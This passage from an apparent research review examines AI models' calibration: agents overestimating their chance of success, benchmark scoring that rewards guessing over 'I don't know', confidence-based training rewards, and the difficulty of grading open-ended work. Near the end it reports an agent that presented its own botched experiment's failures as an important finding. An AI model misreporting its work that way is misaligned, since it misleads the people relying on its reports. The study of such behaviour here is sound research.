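If a model estimates its chance of completing a contract at 0.7, its expected earnings are 40 cents, so accepting makes sense. But if its true chance is 0.5, it will earn nothing on average. The researchers chose contracts so that each model could complete about half of them. They found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, and that the poor results came from estimates that were too high.

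The models could see how their earlier contracts had turned out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut the share it accepted to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Its ability to rank tasks did not improve, so it gained by turning down more of the contracts it had already rated as risky. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many and made almost no profit. All the models still predicted success more than half the time.

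*Blind Spots* (2026), a more recent comparison, also found overconfidence. It tested several models on command-line tasks and asked them to forecast their success before they took any action. The table shows by how many percentage points the average forecast exceeded the actual success rate.

| Model | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 22 | 24 |
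| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 | 41 |

GLM-5.2, a frontier model, was the least overconfident of the models tested. All the models lowered their forecasts on the harder benchmark, but not by enough. These figures measure calibration, not how well the models ranked the tasks.

### Estimates during and after a task

An agent learns more as it works, so its estimate should improve. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the ideal confidence at step t as

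cₜ ≈ P(Y = 1 | hₜ)

where Y is 1 if the agent eventually completes the task, and hₜ is everything it has seen and done so far. The definition uses eventual success because a task can have many valid routes, so it may be unclear whether a single step is correct. Pooling estimates from many tasks and steps can also make an agent's foresight look better than it is, since some tasks are easier and some estimates come later in the work.

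Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after each action on 499 tasks that involved fixing real software. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete, which at first made them better at ranking tasks by their chance of success. Their confidence then rose slowly on tasks they would fail, until the ranking was worse than at the start. Most OpenAI models ranked tasks better as they worked.

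Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others. In their survey of metacognition, Liu and colleagues also cite evidence that long reasoning can improve a model's answers while making the model worse at judging them.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks. For each task, separate copies of the same model estimated the chance of success. One copy saw only the task and the existing code, another reviewed the finished work, and a third was told to look for bugs before estimating. None could run the code.

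| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Gemini was the most overconfident at every stage. Seeing the finished work did not help any model tell success from failure. The AUROC was 0.53 to 0.64 for estimates made beforehand and 0.51 to 0.58 for ordinary reviews afterwards, although with only 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one example, one model's estimated chance of success rose from 45% before the work to 82% after it, but the solution failed.

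Looking for bugs lowered every model's estimates. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell about equally for successful and failed work (by 0.11 and 0.12), so subtracting a constant would have had the same effect. The other two models' estimates fell more for failed work, which raised Gemini's AUROC from 0.51 to 0.57 and Claude's from 0.55 to 0.64. These gains could be due to chance.

Kaddour and colleagues also had copies of each model judge unfinished work. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and the other two models' estimates fell by 20 percentage points. The estimates fell by similar amounts whether the work later succeeded or failed, so the declines were of little use for predicting failure. In the earlier study by Barkan and colleagues, the Sonnet models had grown more confident. The difference may come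 from the instructions, since Kaddour and colleagues told the copies to look for signs of confusion, while the earlier study asked the agents about their own progress.

Asking a different model for a forecast would not have solved the problem. For 87% of the tasks, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the attempt would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. When the models looked for bugs in the finished work, they agreed on only 44% of the tasks, and 38% of their shared predictions were right.

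## Training rewards and subjects where answers cannot be marked

Whether a model declines a question depends partly on how its developers score "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing can only help their score. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

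### When guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × c

With no penalty, the expected score is simply p, so answering beats abstaining however unsure the model is. To make abstention the better choice below a confidence threshold t, Kalai and colleagues set the penalty at:

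c = t / (1 − t)

The expected score from answering is then zero when p = t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3. At 60% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

| Penalty per error | Threshold | Expected score at 60% sure | At 75% sure | At 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
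| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −1.5 | 0 |

(The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for answering "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades open-ended replies from 1 to 10, and the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing false statements. On most of these tests, a model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know".

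They propose stating the confidence threshold for answering and the penalty for a wrong answer in each question's instructions, as some human exams do. If the rule is hidden, a cautious model does better when the penalty is high and a bold one when it is low, so neither is better in general. Stating the rule allows a single model to do best at every threshold, and evaluators can check whether its errors fall as the threshold rises.

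The argument shows which behaviour scores highest, but not that benchmarks caused any particular model to guess, because developers do not have to train a model the way a leaderboard marks it. But the verifiers used in reinforcement learning commonly give no credit for abstention either, so the same arithmetic applies during training.

To follow a stated threshold, a model must have a usable estimate of p and act on it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Gemma 3 27B received no threshold at first and tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below 38.6%. By the formula above, that would be the right policy if the penalty for an error were about 0.63 points. When the researchers told it to use particular thresholds, it abstained more often as the threshold rose. But *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out that abstention can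 result from the prompt as well as from uncertainty, so a higher rate of refusals doesn't by itself show that a model compared its confidence with the threshold.

### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

Language models are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining alone. Kalai and colleagues reprint an example from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy. After reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy less closely.

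Pretraining favours calibration because it penalises a model for giving the actual text a low probability. If the model gave some class of statements too much probability overall, scaling that probability down would reduce the penalty, and training tends to make such easy improvements. A reward for right answers has no such effect, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a fact the model is sure of.

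A well-calibrated pretrained model can still make things up. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen someone's birthday can only spread its probability over the possible dates, and any date it picks will almost certainly be wrong. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. Their reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how likely the next one was to be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

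The result assumes error-free training text, so a model trained on real text could make more errors. It applies only to models fitted to reproduce the distribution of their training text. A program that looked answers up in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent a birthday, but it would imitate ordinary writing poorly. Developers therefore have to teach abstention after pretraining, when rewards for right answers encourage guessing.

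### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested a different reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason about a question, answer it and state a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward was:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term is the usual reward for correctness, and the second is the Brier score, which penalises the gap between confidence and outcome. The table shows the expected reward for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

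| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.20 |

A model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true probability of being right, p. That expected reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Both terms are necessary because, with the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero.

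Unlike a penalty for errors, this reward never makes abstention the best choice, because even a wild guess earns slightly more than zero if the model reports low confidence in it. The model therefore keeps answering, and the user has to decide what to do with low-confidence answers.

The researchers trained one set of models on questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one article. They supplied eight paragraphs with each question, but left out some or all of the relevant ones in two thirds of cases. They trained another set on 15,000 mathematics problems. For both sets, they compared their reward with an ordinary one given only for right answers, then tested the models on several question sets not used in their training. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence.

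| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Calibration error, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before HotpotQA | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Before mathematics | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics, ordinary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
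| Mathematics, confidence reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The ordinary reward reduced calibration error on the task used for training, probably because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already too high. On other tasks, accuracy rose less or hardly at all, and calibration got worse. The confidence reward improved calibration on every task, with almost no loss of accuracy on the trained one, but calibration error on unfamiliar tasks was still large, at 0.21 to 0.25. There, the model also gave contradictory answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 1.

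Most of the improvement came from the reward. The models trained with it also wrote an analysis of their own uncertainty before stating a confidence, but this had a smaller effect. When Damani and colleagues told the HotpotQA model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on that task rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained with the ordinary reward to write the same kind of analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

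### How the training transfers

A developer could instead leave the model unchanged and train a separate detector on its marked answers. Damani and colleagues trained two such detectors on mathematics, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B used as a classifier and a linear probe on the first model's final layer.

| Source of confidence | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier | 0.78 | 0.55 |
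| Linear probe | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Model trained with the confidence reward | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The classifier was the best of the three on mathematics but lost most of its advantage elsewhere. The model's stated confidence lost less, and after training on HotpotQA it lost almost nothing, with an AUROC of 0.69 on that task and 0.68 on the others. The missing paragraphs may have helped, since noticing absent evidence is useful in more subjects than noticing signs of a faulty calculation.

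The researchers suggest that a model may generalise better when it uses the same internal representations to solve a problem and to judge its solution. They did not test whether the stated confidence followed correctness or only output consistency, and an AUROC of 0.68 is compatible with either. In 2026, Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence followed output consistency on unfamiliar subjects. Programming probes also failed when Campos and colleagues moved them from competition problems to practical tasks that year, which is another reason not to expect good results on one marked subject to hold in the next.

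Training that improves calibration can also reduce accuracy. In one version, the researchers first trained the model to imitate 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, then trained it on mathematics with the confidence reward. This version had the lowest calibration error on other subjects (0.18), but its accuracy on them was 43.8%, compared with 47.8% for the untrained model.

### Abstention in reasoning models

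Frequent marking in a subject does not seem to teach models to recognise unanswerable questions in it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions that a model should decline, or at least not answer definitively. Some had unknown answers, some rested on false premises, and others left out necessary information. Training models to reason at length made their abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training provides the most feedback. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones.

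The scoring rule may explain part of this. If every training problem has an answer and only the right one earns a reward, a response that calls a problem unsolvable never earns a reward. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to state this in their output.

Both papers date from 2025, and the models they tested are no longer current. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that penalises errors, provides more recent figures for factual questions. It contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its main score, which runs from −100 to 100, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones equally and ignores refusals, so it corresponds to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 0.5. When it released the benchmark,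 the company Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

The best models have since improved a great deal. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision from October 2026, removed questions that most models had come to answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to the other 9%, so it still gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right.

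How good this score is depends on the penalty for an error. With the same answers, a penalty of 3 would reduce the score from 67 to about 43, and a penalty of 9 to about −29. The model might decline more questions if told about the larger penalty, so these figures describe its behaviour under one rule, not its ability to follow others.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

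Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a much smaller model, is at only 8%. But the formula leaves out right answers, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score of zero. Suppose a small model knows the answers to 200 of 1,000 questions. It answers 100 of those correctly, answers 72 other questions wrongly and declines the remaining 828. Its hallucination rate is 72 out of the 900 it did not get right, or 8%, although it declined half of the questions it knew. A low rate shows that a model will abstain, but to find out whether it abstains on the right questions, an evaluator also has to make it answer the ones it declined.

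### Subjects without an answer key

Every question in such a benchmark has an agreed answer, although even agreed answers cause mistakes in marking. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a program may mark a valid answer wrong because the key does not list that name for it. In other subjects there is no key to correct:

- A scientist asks which of three research projects deserves a year's work. An expert could form an opinion, but the only full check is to carry out all three.
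- A company asks whether to enter a new market. The result arrives years later and depends partly on luck.
- A student asks whether it is ever right to punish someone who could not have acted otherwise. Philosophers who have read all the relevant arguments still disagree.

Models' training data includes a great deal about all three subjects, but nobody can mark their answers with a simple rule. Developers can instead reward responses that people or other models rate highly. If those ratings favor clear recommendations, the training would discourage models from expressing doubt, as the WildBench instructions might.

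Researchers also use marked answers to build and test detectors. A correctness probe needs answers labelled right or wrong, which these subjects lack. Semantic entropy needs no labels, but a developer would need to know which verdicts on punishment are right to test whether stable ones are more likely to be right. Using one detector's scores as labels for another would show only whether the two agree.

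Reliable competence means being usually right, and it is unclear what that means for the question about punishment, where no answer is accepted as right. A developer can still mark some aspects of an essay, such as whether it reports a philosopher's view accurately, whether its conclusion follows from its premises and whether it mentions a standard objection. A model that does well on all of these may still weigh the arguments badly.

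### How models perform on open-ended work

Human assessments suggest that models are weaker where success is harder to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

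Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, found a similar pattern when it gave models its staff's tasks and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgement.

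One failure shows why such work is hard to mark automatically. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A program could have confirmed that the code ran and that the percentage was correct, but noticing that the experiment was at fault required someone who understood its purpose.

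*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, found that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees. Such failures matter for training because developers often use language models to grade open-ended answers. A grader that missed a flaw like Astra's could reward work that a human expert would mark down.

These studies do not show that sparse feedback causes the gap, because open-ended tasks also tend to be longer, depend on more background knowledge and leave more room for mistakes. To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the tasks the same.

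### Substitutes for marks

Some answers can be marked only later. A model can state a probability that a company's new product will reach a given level of sales, and a developer can check the result in two years. A single outcome is weak evidence of the model's reliability, because a good forecast can still miss, so the developer needs many forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated model gives a probability of 70% to each of 200 independent events, the share that happen will usually fall between 64% and 76%. Business forecasts are rarely independent, since one recession can affect them all, so a developer would need more of them to be equally certain.

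The delay also means that the developer will probably have replaced the model by the time the outcomes arrive, and a probe fitted to the old model's hidden states may not work on the new one. Researchers can shorten the wait by asking about events that took place after a model's training data ended. Waiting cannot settle other questions, such as the one about punishment or whether the First World War would have broken out if the archduke's car had not taken a wrong turn.

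Experts can mark some of the remaining answers. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare an AI agent's freelance work with a paid professional's, and a project counts as automated if the agent's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports an automation rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index was released. Evaluators can judge whether a client would accept a piece of graphic design, even though there is no single right answer.

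Experts' marks contain errors, which make a detector look worse than it is. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and a panel marks each answer wrongly with probability e, whatever the detector's score. Then:

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − 2e) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If the panel of experts errs 20% of the time, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 will appear to score 0.68. A developer can estimate the panel's error rate from how often the experts disagree and correct for it.

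Errors that the panel shares with the model are more dangerous. If most specialists hold a mistaken view, the training text will be full of it, the model will repeat it consistently, and the panel will mark it as right. A detector that tracks only the consistency of outputs will then appear to detect correctness. Checking for disagreement among the experts won't reveal the problem, because they agree on such questions. Choosing panel members from opposing schools of thought would help, but it would also leave more answers without a verdict.

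The remaining option is to train a detector on subjects where answers can be marked, then test it on another such subject whose marks were kept out of training. Researchers could leave out law, then medicine, then history, and measure how well the detector does each time. Damani and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment. Their classifier fell from 0.78 to 0.55, and a developer who trains on mathematics alone might expect a similar fall.

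Even if the detector passed these tests, that would not show that it works in philosophy, because every test subject would have an answer key and philosophy, unlike law and medicine, does not. Researchers could partly address this by ranking the test subjects by how much feedback the model had received in each. If the detector did steadily worse as feedback became sparser, they would have grounds to expect poor results in philosophy. Equally good results across the subjects would give some reason for optimism, though no proof. This ranking requires knowing what the model was rewarded for, which few developers disclose in as much detail as Olmo 3's developers do.

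### Testing for a trace of reward

An observer might not need those records if feedback left a trace in the model's hidden states. A probe could then indicate that a question belongs to a subject in which the model's answers were seldom marked, even if the model had read a lot about it. Damani and colleagues had nearly the right conditions to test this, because their models shared the same pretraining text but were trained with different rewards. But they trained their probe to predict correctness, so it does not show whether the model represents how much feedback it received on a subject.

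Comparing real subjects would not answer the question. A probe could easily separate mathematics, which developers reward heavily, from philosophy, which they do not, by recognising equations. Rewarding answers about one of two groups of invented people would avoid this problem but leave two others, because the rewarded group would also get more practice and the model would probably become more accurate about it. A fuller experiment could control for both:

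1. Researchers write 60 invented legal codes of similar length and difficulty, and train a model on the same amount of text about each.
2. They assign the codes at random to three groups of 20. In the first, reinforcement learning rewards right answers. In the second, the model answers just as many questions, but its rewards are random. It gets no practice on the third.
3. They train a probe on some of the codes to predict the group from the hidden state at the end of a question, and test it on codes left out of the probe's training.
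4. They repeat the test using only questions that the model answers correctly equally often in all three groups.

Because the rewarded codes are chosen at random, the probe cannot tell the groups apart by the codes' content or by how much text exists about them. If the probe separates the rewarded codes from the randomly rewarded ones, even when accuracy is equal, the hidden states carry a trace of informative feedback. If it separates only the practised codes from the unpractised ones, the trace reflects practice. The researchers could then shift the hidden states along the probe's direction to see whether the model abstains more often.

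Even a clear trace would need careful interpretation, because a model may be competent in a subject where it received no feedback. The confidence reward improved calibration on tasks that Damani and colleagues had not rewarded, and in the experiment by Yin and colleagues, training on chat improved mathematics. For the question about the archduke's car, a probe of this kind could show the user that nobody had marked the model's answers to similar questions, but not whether this particular answer was good.
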